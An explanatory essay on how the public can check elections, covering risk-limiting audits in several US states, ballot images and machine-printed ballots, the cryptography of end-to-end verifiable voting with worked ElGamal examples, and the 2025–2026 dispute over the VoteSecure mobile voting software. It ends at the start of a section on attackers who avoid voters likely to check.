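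Software then uses the seed to choose the sample. In one common method, it writes the number 1 after the seed, hashes the result and divides the hash by the number of ballots in the manifest. The remainder, plus one, is the position of the first ballot to fetch. Writing 2 after the seed gives the second ballot, and so on. The positions are as unpredictable as the dice rolls, but the same seed always gives the same ballots. Anyone who has the seed, the manifest and a description of the method can rerun the draw and compare their list with the official one.

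A spectator can see whether officials type in the digits shown on the dice. Viewers at home have to trust that the dice are fair and the livestream is live, and some will not if everyone rolling works for the office that oversees the election. Officials could largely remove this worry by letting visitors roll some of the dice. If representatives of rival parties roll just five, those five digits have 100,000 possible values, and nobody who has tampered with the count can hide the changes from that many different samples.

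Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit this way on 18 November 2026. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, traced the audit to a 2021 law that gave officials five years to run pilots before audits became mandatory. The secretary of state rolled for a 10-digit seed on a livestream, as Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026) had announced. The audit covered the US Senate race, in which the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by almost 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). With a 12-point lead, a ballot-polling audit at a 5% risk limit would need only about 420 ballots statewide on average. By early December,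 news coverage had reported only the audit's launch.

### Fetching and reading the ballots

The hand count is the easiest part for an untrained person to judge. Boulder County, Colorado, reported in *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) that the secretary of state's office had assigned it 289 specific ballots out of the 100,423 cast there. An audit board, with three members appointed by each of the two main parties, compared each of these paper ballots with the machine's record of it and found no discrepancies. Colorado reported none statewide in November either, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

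An observer at a ballot-level audit can check that workers open the listed box, take out the listed ballot and read it correctly. She cannot tell whether the machine record on the screen is the one the county submitted before the draw. To check that herself, she would need the cast-vote records, and publishing them can expose voters whose pattern of choices is unusual. Publishing batch tallies carries much less of this risk, so outsiders can recheck more of a batch audit than of a ballot-level one, although the batch audit requires far more hand counting.

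Counters must use judgment to read some ballots. In November 2026, Kansas officials checked ballots from several close races by hand. In three statewide contests with 1.119 million voters, the check changed a total of fewer than 100 votes. According to KMUW's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026), the state's elections director attributed every change to voters who had half-filled an oval, circled a name or otherwise marked the ballot oddly. An observer can see such a mark herself and object if she thinks the counters have misread it.

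Hand counters also make mistakes. Wyoming had local residents hand-count 5% of the ballots in certain races that November, a fixed share with no stopping rule. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and blamed the hand counters for all of them. In Tarrant County, Texas, at least 50 paid workers from both parties counted about 95,000 ballots after a state senate runoff in January 2026. KERA News' *Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny ahead of Tarrant County* (2026) reports that the only errors they found were their own, and that they had to redo parts of the count to correct them.

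Officials who blame discrepancies on the people counting are probably right most of the time, but an observer should ask how they know. A second count of the same batch, in public view, would settle the question. For the 2024 presidential audit, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reported that 381 of 442 batches matched exactly and that the other 61 fell within "an expected margin of error for a hand count". These figures show how large the differences were, but not what caused them. A properly run risk-limiting audit does not depend on knowing the cause, because if a discrepancy favoured the winner, the calculation counts it against the winner, whoever made the mistake.

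### Deciding when to stop

After the count, software combines the hand tallies from all the counties and calculates whether the evidence meets the risk limit. Officials tend to announce a match rate rather than the result of this calculation. For the June runoff, Georgia reported agreement of more than 99.99%. In November, auditors there checked 20 contests in 600 batches holding 1,050,204 ballots, about a quarter of all those cast, and 99.98% of their readings matched, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

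A high match rate does not by itself confirm a winner. If 100 votes out of a million decide a race, a mismatch of 0.02% could mean 200 wrong votes, enough to reverse the result. The measured risk in each contest is the figure to look for. It is the largest chance that the sample would have looked this favourable to the winner if the winner had really lost, and it has to be at or below the risk limit before the auditors stop. Anyone with the machine tallies and the hand tallies can calculate it, though most people would need someone else to do it for them.

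A spectator in one county sees very little of a statewide audit. Georgia's 401 batches in June averaged between two and three for each of its 159 counties. The state's elections director, Blake Evans, told Homan that anybody can watch their county audit its ballots. A party or civic group with one volunteer in every county could write down all the hand tallies and compare them with the state's report. An official who altered a tally after the count would then risk exposure. A lone observer can make this comparison only for the tables she watched, and has to trust other people for the rest.

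### Whether these are the ballots that voters cast

The audit checks the machine count against the paper in the boxes, so its result is only as reliable as that paper. Nine days passed between Georgia's June runoff and the start of the audit, and fifteen between the Texas election and the dice roll. Few members of the public can watch a storeroom for that long. On the day of the audit, an observer may be able to check that a box's seal is unbroken and that its number matches a log, but officials keep both the log and the spare seals.

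If someone swaps ballots in storage but leaves the machine count alone, the auditors will find discrepancies and order a full hand count, which may name the wrong winner. The assurance that an audit cannot overturn a correct result therefore also depends on the chain of custody. If the same person can also alter the machine records to match the new ballots, the auditors will find nothing wrong.

Counties look for added or missing ballots by comparing totals, a process called reconciliation. Boulder County checks that there are no more votes than ballots and no more ballots than eligible voters. This can expose a box of extra ballots, but not a false ballot that replaces a real one. The number of registered voters is a loose upper limit, since Boulder had 230,246, more than twice the number of ballots cast. Comparing the ballots with the list of people who voted is a much stricter test. Boulder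 posted its reconciliation report online, so residents can at least see which figures the county compared.

Everyday mistakes can cause the same kind of trouble as fraud. Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026), in *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*, interviewed 14 US election officials and surveyed 45, reaching 50 people in all. Of the 45 surveyed, 33 had seen preventable mistakes with election technology. At one polling place, workers who meant to close the polls pressed a neighbouring button and switched the scanner off. The official in charge had to retrieve the machine that night and close the polls properly before anyone could read the results. At another, an experienced manager pressed "cancel" at an unfamiliar prompt on the voter check-in device, then let the voter vote. The day's numbers were off by one, and the record that this person had voted may have been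 lost. Gomen and colleagues also mention Georgia workers who scanned some ballots twice and then could not tell which ones.

Each of these mistakes can make a record that an audit uses inaccurate. If workers scan 50 ballots twice and officials copy the manifest from the scanner, the manifest lists 50 ballots that do not exist. Auditors score missing ballots against the winner, so too many missing ballots will force a needless full count. Gomen and colleagues conclude that a risk-limiting audit's guarantee does not hold when the ballot records are inaccurate.

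Their study does not measure how often this happens. They recruited volunteers through personal contacts and professional mailing lists. Most of the officials they surveyed did not think that such mistakes change the final count. The officials are probably right about most contests, since an error in the manifest has to be about as large as the margin to void the risk limit. In a local race decided by a handful of votes, one double-scanned batch could be large enough. One official also said that many colleagues now prefer to phone each other instead of writing, even about matters that need a paper trail, because anyone can request public records. This makes custody harder for outsiders to check.

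### Can pictures of ballots replace the paper?

Besides the hand count, which covered 600 batches after the November 2026 election, Georgia has software re-read a scanned image of every ballot. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that reviewers found discrepancies on 204 of that election's 4.2 million ballots, too few to change the outcome in any of 1,155 contests.

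Enhanced Voting, the company that does this work, explained its method after the previous year's election. According to *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2025), counties upload the images, the cast-vote records and the announced results. The company's software reads the printed words or filled ovals in each image, makes its own count, and compares it, ballot by ballot, with the original count. County staff look at any image the software cannot interpret. In November 2025, there were 1,364 such images out of 1,581,539.

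An image review can find errors that a sample would almost certainly miss. In Hall County in 2025, reviewers found a single ballot whose printed words differed from the machine's record, but they could not tell from the image which was right. Officials had to go back to the paper and rescan that batch, and then certified corrected totals.

A worse problem is that the images come from the same scanners that produced the count. A scanner running an attacker's software could report false votes and save altered pictures to match. Matt Bernhard, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote a 2019 paper on automated ways to manipulate ballot images. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they assume the images are genuine, even though current voting systems do not attach cryptographic signatures that would help prove it. They conclude that software independence still requires an audit of the paper ballots,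 and that reviewing images cannot replace it.

Ballot images cannot replace paper, but they can extend a paper audit to contests that nobody has time to count by hand. A member of the public can confirm less of an image review than of a hand count. Observers cannot watch people count ballots at a table, and anyone who wants to repeat the review needs the images and software to read them.

### Ballots that a machine printed

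About 99% of the ballots in Georgia's November 2025 election came from ballot-marking devices. The voter makes her choices on a touchscreen, and the device prints them on paper both in words and as a QR code, a barcode that people cannot read. The scanner counts the votes from the code, while hand counters and the image software read the words. The two audits can therefore reveal a mismatch between the words and the code, but they cannot show whether the device printed the choices the voter made on the screen.

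Georgia officials blurred this difference in July 2026. The Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reported that an image review of the June runoff had found 23 discrepancies, all on hand-marked ballots, and none on the 1,079,408 machine-printed ballots. It called the machine-printed ballots "100% accurate" and the result a sign of the risk in marking ballots by hand.

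The review cannot support that claim. Two readers will sometimes disagree about a pen mark because it can be ambiguous, but a printed name is clear even when it is the wrong name. If a faulty device printed "Jones" in both the words and the code for every voter who touched "Smith", the reviewers would count all of those ballots as accurate.

Only the voter can catch such an error, and she has to do it before she hands in the paper. In the mock election, only about 7% of voters noticed the altered votes on their printouts, and Gomen and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that voters rarely check their votes without guidance. Even a careful voter may not have enough information to check her printout. Wilson and colleagues found 1,446 printouts from one Georgia county that showed "Vote for Yes" or "Vote for No" without naming the question.

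Georgia lawmakers have voted to stop using QR codes for the official count, and the state expects to have a new voting system by 2028. A scanner that read the printed words would count the text that voters can see, though it would not make voters more likely to read that text.

### Auditing one contest and trusting the rest

An audit provides evidence only about the contests it covers. Pennsylvania audited one contest in November 2026, the only contested statewide race on the ballot. Georgia audited one in 2024, two in May 2026 and 20 of more than a thousand that November. Contests with wide margins take the least work to audit, but a machine error is also least likely to have changed their winners. Confirming the result of a 12-point Senate race in Texas provides no evidence about a close race for a county office on the same ballot.

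Some faults affect only one contest. In 2025, Toombs County, Georgia, put a school bond question on the ballots of people in the city of Vidalia, who were not entitled to vote on it because the city has its own school system. Officials noticed during early voting, replaced the ballots and discarded those votes. If they had missed the mistake, even a perfect audit of a statewide race on the same ballots would not have revealed it. A spectator should therefore ask who chose the contest to audit, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the margins. Drawing the contest at random in public, along with the ballots, would remove the suspicion that officials had picked an easy one.

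### Was Georgia's 2020 count a risk-limiting audit?

Several of these weaknesses came up together in a dispute over the 2020 presidential election. Georgia officials announced the state's first risk-limiting audit, and the counties ended up counting every presidential vote by hand (Scanlan, 2020, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*). They read about 5 million ballots, according to Atlanta's daily newspaper (AJC, 2024), and confirmed that Joe Biden had won.

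Stark does not accept that this was a risk-limiting audit, even though a full count has no sampling error. His argument follows from the conditions for an evidence-based election that he and Appel set out, one of which is that voters verify their paper ballots. Georgia's in-person voters used ballot-marking devices, and most voters do not proofread the printouts. If the devices had misprinted enough votes to change the winner, counting every printout by hand would have confirmed the wrong winner with certainty. The count also covered only one contest, so it could not confirm the results of the others on the ballot.

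Defenders of such counts can answer that the printout lists the voter's choices in plain words, which she can check before scanning it. Wilson and colleagues describe Georgia's printouts this way, and Rivest and Wack treated ballot-marking devices as software-independent for the same reason. The hand counters also read the words and ignored the codes, so they would have exposed a hacked scanner or a false QR code if either had changed the winner.

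Stark is right about the name, given how rarely voters check their printouts. But the count was still valuable because it tested the scanners' result against every available piece of paper. Pennsylvania's officials say their own audits confirm whether counties tabulated the paper accurately enough for a full hand count to produce the same outcome, a description both sides could accept. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, went further at the dice roll in May 2026, saying the process is designed to catch any error large enough to affect the outcome. For machine-printed ballots, it can do so only if the printed words match what the voters chose.

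## How can a receipt show that a vote was counted without showing how it was cast?

Unlike a risk-limiting audit, end-to-end verifiable voting lets a voter check whether her own ballot reached the count. She does this by matching her receipt to an entry on the public bulletin board. The board shows each vote only in encrypted form, so neither the entry nor the receipt reveals how she voted.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on whether their town should build a swimming pool. A public list of names and votes would be easy to check, but it would reveal who opposed the pool. An end-to-end system can still publish the list with names if it encrypts the votes. The list goes on a bulletin board, which Keeler and Smyth describe as a log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter.

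Encryption creates two problems, which designers solve separately. Nobody can count votes they cannot read, and Ann cannot tell whether the entry beside her name stands for yes or no.

### Adding votes without opening them

Many private organisations run elections with Helios, a web-based system that uses ElGamal encryption. Keeler and Smyth illustrate this encryption with very small numbers, and their key also works for the swimming-pool vote. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so 5 × 5 = 25 becomes 2.

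The election has a public key, 8, and a secret key, 6. They are a pair because 5 to the power of 6 leaves a remainder of 8. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret key by trial and error. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the secret key from the public one on today's computers.

To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the voter's device picks a random number r and posts two numbers, 5^r and 5^v × 8^r.

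| Voter | Vote (secret) | Random number (secret) | First number posted | Second number posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

Ann and Cara both voted yes, but their entries look unrelated because their devices picked different random numbers. Without the random numbers, all yes votes would look the same, and anyone could encrypt a "yes" and see whose entry matched.

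To count the votes, anyone can multiply the entries together. The first numbers give 10 × 20 × 2 = 400, which leaves 9, and the second numbers give 7 × 16 × 21 = 2,352, which leaves 6. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the pair (9, 6) encrypts 1 + 0 + 1. The holder of the secret key raises 9 to the power of the key, 6, which leaves 3, and then divides the pair's second number by 3. This gives 2, which is also what 5 squared leaves, so there were two yes votes, counted without decrypting Ann's, Ben's or Cara's entry.

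Cryptographers call this homomorphic tallying. In a race with several candidates, each voter posts an encrypted 0 or 1 for each candidate, and each candidate's column has its own total.

### Splitting the key

Whoever knows the secret key could also use it to decrypt Ann's entry. Designers therefore divide the key among several trustees, ideally people with opposing interests. Suppose three trustees choose the secret numbers 1, 2 and 3. Each raises 5 to the power of their number, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. The three remainders are 5, 2 and 10. Their product is 100, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and this 8 is the public key. The secret key is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but no trustee has to learn it.

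When voting ends, each trustee raises 9, the first half of the encrypted total, to the power of their own secret number. They publish the results, 9, 12 and 16. Multiplying these gives 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3, the number needed to open the total. The trustees could open Ann's entry in the same way, but only if all three took part, so one honest trustee is enough to keep her vote secret.

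This arrangement also lets one careless trustee ruin an election. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held its officers' election on Helios and required all three trustees' keys to obtain the result. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could learn the result, according to the association's announcement, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association will require any two of three keys in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

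Geometry makes such a rule possible. The secret key is the height of a straight line at zero, and each trustee knows the line's height at one other point. Two heights determine the line and therefore the key, but a single height is compatible with every possible key. Requiring three out of five trustees, as in Keeler and Smyth's example, takes a curve that three points determine instead of a line. A lower threshold makes a lost key less damaging but makes conspiracy easier. Under the association's new rule, two trustees acting together could read every vote.

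### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A dishonest participant could still falsify the total. Ben's device could encrypt 100 instead of 0, and nobody would notice until the total came out too high. A trustee could also publish a wrong number. If the third trustee published 9 instead of 16, the total would change from two yes votes to none.

Zero-knowledge proofs prevent both kinds of cheating. The third trustee must show that the same secret number turned 5 into 10 and 9 into 16, without revealing that the number is 3:

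1. The trustee picks a new random number, say 4, and publishes 5^4 and 9^4, which leave 4 and 6.
2. A checker picks a number as a challenge, say 2.
3. The trustee answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.
4. The checker tests whether 5^10 equals 4 × 10², and whether 9^10 equals 6 × 16². Both sides of the first equation leave 9 and both sides of the second leave 18, so the trustee passes.

The answer 10 does not reveal the secret 3 because the checker does not know the random number 4. A trustee who published a false number could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size. In most election systems, software computes the challenge by hashing the numbers the trustee has already published, so no checker has to be present and anyone can test the proof afterwards. A similar proof accompanies every ballot and shows that it contains either 0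 or 1, without showing which.

A conversation like this convinces only someone who knows that the challenge was unpredictable. Anybody could invent a challenge of 2 and an answer of 10, then work backwards to find opening numbers that fit. A transcript alone is therefore worthless as evidence, which helps stop vote-selling.

These guarantees depend on the designers getting every detail right. Researchers who examined version 2.1 of sVote, a system proposed for Swiss government elections, found several errors that could let someone manipulate votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

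### Shuffling instead of adding

Simple addition does not work for every ballot. If a voter writes in a name or ranks ten candidates, officials need to see her complete choices to count them. For such elections, designers use a mixnet, in which computers run by different organisations shuffle the encrypted votes in turn before anyone decrypts them.

Reordering the entries wouldn't hide Ann's vote if her entry still read (10, 7), so each computer also changes every entry by multiplying it by an encryption of zero. Encrypting zero with the random number 1 gives (5, 8). Multiplying (10, 7) by this gives (50, 56), which leaves (4, 10). The new pair still decrypts to 1, but nobody without the key or the random number can connect it to the old one. After the last shuffle, the trustees decrypt the entries one by one, with no names attached. Only one computer in the series needs to be honest to break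 the link between voters and votes.

Each computer must then prove that it has not replaced any votes, without revealing its shuffle. One way is for it to make a practice shuffle of the same input and let a coin toss decide what it must disclose. On heads, it shows how it got from the input to the practice list, and on tails, it shows how the practice list turns into the real output. If the real output contains an altered vote, at least one of these steps must be false, so each toss has at least an even chance of exposing it. After forty tosses, each with a new practice list, a cheat has less than one chance in a trillion of escaping detection. Neither answer alone reveals where Ann's vote is in the real output. Modern systems use faster proofs that do the same job.

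Homomorphic tallying publishes only totals, but a mixnet publishes every anonymous ballot. This leaves it open to the Italian attack, in which a vote buyer looks for an agreed pattern of choices among the published ballots. Mixnets also need unpredictable shuffles, because anyone who can reverse a shuffle can recover the original order of the ballots. This happened recently in Georgia, though without a mixnet. Ballot scanners there shuffle their electronic records before officials publish them, but the shuffle can be reversed. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), published on CITP Blog by a technology policy centre at Princeton University, Max Springer explains how he recovered the order of 1.5 million ballots from the May 2026 primary, 98.9% of those cast in person. It took him a few hours with AI tools and public records. Anyone who knows this order and when a person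 voted can find that person's ballot. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2022, but some states have not installed the software update that fixes it.

### Checking a ballot that the voter cannot read

The proofs show that Ann's entry is a valid vote and that the total includes it, but not that the entry matches the choice she made. Her device could display "yes" and encrypt a 0, and every proof would still succeed, because 0 is a valid vote.

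Ann cannot do the arithmetic in her head, and if the device simply told her the random number, she would have a proof of her vote that she could sell. The Benaloh challenge, which Helios uses, avoids this by testing ballots that will not count:

1. Ann chooses yes. The device encrypts her vote and commits itself by showing her the result, (10, 7), or a hash of it.
2. Only then does she say whether she wants to cast this ballot or challenge it.
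3. If she casts it, the encrypted vote goes on the bulletin board, and what the device showed her is her receipt.
4. If she challenges it, the device must reveal the random number, 3. Any other computer can then confirm that the entry contains a yes vote. An encrypted no would have been (10, 6), and the device could not have passed it off as a yes, because in this example only the random number 3 gives a first number of 10.
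5. The challenged ballot is void. Ann votes again, for anyone she likes, and may challenge as often as she wants.

Ann never checks the ballot she casts, but she is protected because the device must commit itself before she reveals whether she will challenge it. If voters challenge one ballot in a hundred at random, a device that cheats on 300 ballots has a 5% chance (0.99^300) of avoiding every challenge. That chance is the same in a city or a whole country. But in a village election where changing 20 votes is enough, the device would escape detection 82% of the time.

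Benaloh and colleagues stress that the device must not be able to predict which voters will never challenge. They also suggest that testers cast dummy votes in public during the election. Because a tester's vote need not be secret, observers can film the whole test, including any cheating by the device. However, Müller and Truderung (2023), in *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device*, conclude from earlier usability studies that people tend not to verify their votes and have serious trouble understanding this kind of check, and they consider it ineffective in practice.

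### Codes on paper

Some systems do the encryption before the voter arrives and print it on the ballot. In Prêt à Voter, which the Australian state of Victoria used for part of its 2014 election, each ballot lists the candidates in a different random order. The voter marks a box beside a name, then tears off the list of names and destroys it. She scans the remaining strip, which has her mark on it, and keeps it as her receipt. A cross in the third box doesn't reveal her choice without the list, but the authority can use the ballot's serial number to work out which candidate was third on that ballot.

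The voter needs to know that the printed order of the candidates matches the order the authority will use to decode her vote. In *A framework for secure electronic voting*, Popoveniuc and Vora describe a printing audit in which the voter takes two ballots, picks one to be checked and votes on the other. This is the Benaloh challenge in paper form. They point out that officials cannot recount such ballots by hand, because the candidates' names are gone.

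Scantegrity II keeps the ordinary ballot, with the names in a fixed order, so officials can still scan it and count it by hand. When the voter fills in an oval, a short code, such as "KT", appears inside it. She can write down the code and the ballot's serial number, then check after the election that the authority's website shows the same code for that ballot. The codes differ from ballot to ballot, so her code doesn't reveal her choice. As with Prêt à Voter, someone must check a sample of unused ballots to confirm that the codes belong to the right candidates.

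The codes also help officials judge complaints. A voter sees only the code for the candidate she marked, so someone who falsely claims that the website shows the wrong code has to guess another code on the same ballot. A two-letter code has 676 possibilities. Benaloh and colleagues note that if thousands of people made false complaints, a few would still guess correctly.

Switzerland's internet voting systems use return codes, which voters receive on a sheet sent by post before the election. Suppose Ann's sheet gives 4731 for yes and 9086 for no. She votes yes on her computer, which sends the encrypted vote to the election servers. The servers use the encrypted vote to work out the code for her choice, then send it back. If malware changed her vote to no, the servers will return 9086, and the malware cannot show her 4731 instead because the codes on her sheet were never on her computer. Ann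 only has to compare the code she receives with the one on her sheet, and unlike the Benaloh challenge, this checks the vote she actually cast.

The code sheet has disadvantages. If an attacker obtains a copy, malware can change the vote and still display the code Ann expects, so the system relies on the printers and the post to keep the sheet secret. Long ballots need long lists of codes, and secure printing is expensive. Anyone who sees both the sheet and the returned code also learns how she voted, whereas a Scantegrity voter leaves the ballot behind and takes home only a code. The cryptography also has to be right. In 2017, researchers found that in another Swiss design, CHVote, a compromised device could obtain the code for one candidate while encrypting a vote for another. The designers fixed this in a later version.

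Estonia uses a second device instead of codes. After Ann votes on her computer, the screen shows a QR code containing the random number from her encrypted vote. Her phone scans it, fetches her ballot from the server and displays her choice. This works for ballots of any length, unless both devices are compromised. But the random number proves how she voted, so she could use it to sell her vote. Estonia therefore lets people vote again later, so that a buyer cannot know whether the vote he saw is the final one.

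Müller and Truderung propose replacing the random number with an interactive zero-knowledge proof. Ann's phone picks the challenge, so it can check the answer, but the transcript proves nothing to a vote buyer because anyone could have made it up. The phone can still read her vote, so she has to trust it to keep the vote secret.

### What each check proves, and to whom

| Link | What a successful check shows | Who can check | What else must be true |
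|---|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | With codes or a second device, the encrypted vote matches the voter's choice. With a challenge, the device was honest on the ballots tested. | Only the voter, except for test ballots | The device cannot tell who will check, or the code sheets stayed secret, or one of two devices is honest |
| Recorded as cast | The voter's encrypted ballot is on the bulletin board | The voter, or anyone she gives the receipt to | Everyone sees the same board, and no two voters have the same receipt |
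| Tallied as recorded | The total matches the board | Anyone with suitable software | The proofs are sound, and every ballot on the board came from an eligible voter |

A dishonest authority could show Ann a list that includes her ballot and show a newspaper a list that leaves it out. To prevent this, the authority should publish a hash commitment to the finished list, and voters and newspapers should confirm that they all have the same commitment.

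Receipts can be duplicated in the same way as pseudonyms. *Clash Attacks on the Verifiability of E-Voting Systems* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2012) showed that if machines can give different voters the same receipt, those voters will all check the same entry, and the authorities can replace the other ballots with their own without being detected. Printing names beside the entries makes this harder, because if two voters had the same receipt, one of them would find the other's name beside it.

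Publishing voters' names also helps expose invented ballots, which none of the three checks reveals. People who didn't vote have little reason to look at the list, but outsiders can find ballots added in their names by comparing the list with the register and asking a sample of the people listed whether they voted. However, publishing the names also lets everyone see who abstained.

Trustees threaten secrecy more than accuracy. If enough of them conspire, they can read every vote, but they cannot produce a valid proof for a false total. Secrecy may also weaken over time. Keeler and Smyth warn that a large quantum computer could break ElGamal encryption. Anyone who had kept a copy of the bulletin board could then read old votes, and see who cast them if the board listed names.

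### What encryption adds to a paper ballot

ElectionGuard, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in 2019, lets officials add these checks to an election that still uses paper. STAR-Vote, an earlier design for Travis County, Texas, had the same aim. Typically, the voter feeds her paper ballot into a scanner. The software encrypts what the scanner read and gives her a code, a hash of the encrypted ballot. If she casts the ballot, the paper goes into the box and the encrypted copy goes on the bulletin board. If she challenges it, the ballot does not count, and the trustees later decrypt the copy so that she can compare it with what she marked. The trustees also decrypt the totals and publish the proofs.

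The encrypted record gives each voter a receipt and also partly protects against tampering with stored ballots. If someone swaps boxes of paper ballots after the polls close, the encrypted record will still show what the scanners read on election day, and a hand count of the paper will disagree with it. Officials would then know something was wrong, but they would have to investigate which record to believe.

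The paper ballots also serve as a backup for the encrypted system. If a trustee loses a key, or someone finds a flaw in the proofs, officials can still count the ballots by hand. But encryption does not catch a ballot-marking device's misprint, because the software encrypts whatever the scanner read.

### Why verifiable internet voting can still be unsafe

In November 2025, the Mobile Voting Foundation (2025), founded by the political strategist Bradley Tusk, announced VoteSecure, open-source software for end-to-end verifiable voting by phone. Tusk argued that it would help soldiers who now return ballots by fax and working parents who cannot get to the polls. He also argued that it would raise turnout in local races that few people vote in. The foundation called secure and verifiable mobile voting "within reach".

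VoteSecure uses most of the techniques above. Before casting a ballot, the voter can open the encrypted version on a second device. She then receives a tracking code for the bulletin board. Trustees shuffle and decrypt the votes and publish proofs. Officials print the decrypted ballots and count them alongside postal ones. Free & Fair, the company that built VoteSecure, described it as a protocol and a software library, "not a complete voting system".

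Andrew Appel, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote *Evidence-Based Elections* with Stark, replied a month later on the CITP Blog in *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025). He made three main objections. Few voters will check, since most do not even read a printed ballot carefully. Malware on the phone can corrupt both the voting app and the checking app. Voters who do detect cheating cannot prove it. If officials cancelled elections because of unproven complaints, any organised group could overturn a result, but if they ignored the complaints, the fraud would stand. Appel pointed out that the builders' own threat analysis marks both such complaints and hacked phones as "out of scope".

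Tusk replied in a radio interview that voters can enter a code on another device to see their ballot, and that each jurisdiction can decide how to handle disputes. He accepted that malware is a risk, but said the same is true of everything people do online, and that polling places and postal voting also go wrong. Appel responded that jurisdictions have no workable method to choose from. A bank can trace a disputed payment and refund it, but officials cannot trace a secret vote. A lost crate of ballots affects one place and is usually noticed, while a single attacker anywhere in the world could change a huge number of votes unnoticed.

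In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* on the CITP Blog. They included Rivest, Stark, Vanessa Teague and Poorvi Vora, four of the six people who wrote *End-to-end verifiability*, so the signers did not reject this kind of cryptography. They reported two further flaws. First, VoteSecure lets a voter check a ballot and then cast that same ballot, so a voter who controls the software on the checking device could extract the random numbers and sell them as proof of her vote. Teague and Olivier Pereira had found the second flaw, a clash attack that would let an attacker steal votes.

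The signers quoted a reply from Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, who led the work at Free & Fair. The two said they shared many of their critics' goals but differed in their "assumptions about what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signers read this as an admission that the criticisms were accurate and that the developers knew no better way. Kiniry and Zimmerman later compared VoteSecure to a car engine in *An open engine for checking ballots*. Whoever builds a complete voting system around it must plan for compromised phones, make the checks easy to use, and decide what happens when a check fails. They say they have corrected three problems found by independent researchers and that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election.

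The critics have the better case on public elections generally. The Benaloh challenge works only if the device cannot predict who will check, but malware on a voter's own phone can learn a good deal about her, including whether she has ever used a checking app. It could then change votes only for people who seem unlikely to check. Leaving the missing safeguards to the complete voting system instead of its core component does not help if, as the signers say, nobody knows how to build them.

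Estonia has held binding elections over the internet since 2005, and supporters can point to it as an example. In a comment below the statement, one of the signers wrote that Estonia's system relies on national identity cards, which the United States does not have, and is still vulnerable to attacks on voters' own devices. The system's source code had been public for more than five years before researchers found a flaw that contradicted the claim that it let voters verify their ballots.

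Tusk's comparison is more convincing for the American military and overseas voters who already return their ballots by email or fax and cannot detect a changed vote. A system with VoteSecure's checks could be an improvement for them, provided that it did not encourage states to offer internet voting to everyone else. Several states are considering wider use, and in February 2026 Coles, of Verified Voting, cited the scientists' statement in a letter opposing electronic ballot return in Maryland.

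Kiniry and Zimmerman themselves helped write *The Future of Voting*, which advised using end-to-end systems widely at polling places first. The Mobile Voting Foundation says VoteSecure follows that report's roadmap. But American polling places have still not adopted such systems widely. In *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, a study led by the standards institute NIST, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues say it is unclear whether wide adoption is feasible.

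## How many voters check their receipts, and what happens when a check fails?

*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) reports that only a very small percentage of voters verified their votes in trials of these systems. A small percentage can be enough to expose a large fraud if the attacker cannot tell who will check. But a voter who finds that her vote is wrong may be unable to prove it, and even if she can, officials may not be able to work out who should have won.

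### Why a few checkers can be enough

Let p be the chance that a voter checks her vote, and t the number of votes that an attacker alters. If voters decide independently, the chance that nobody checks any of the altered votes is (1 − p)^t. The chance that at least one voter notices is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^t.

Suppose 10,000 people vote in a town and one candidate leads by 1,000 votes. To wipe out that lead, an attacker has to switch 500 votes to the runner-up. If just 1% of voters, about 100 people, check their receipts, the chance that at least one of the 500 affected voters notices is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

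| Votes altered | 0.1% of voters check | 1% check | 5% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Chance that at least one voter notices, if all voters are equally likely to check and all who check do it properly.*

The chance of catching at least one switched vote passes 95% once p multiplied by t reaches 3. As with the Benaloh challenge, the size of the electorate does not matter. In a state with ten million voters, an attacker would have to switch 50,000 votes to erase a one-point margin. If 1,000 checkers were spread evenly across the state, they would have a 99% chance of catching at least one switch.

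### Attackers who know whom to avoid

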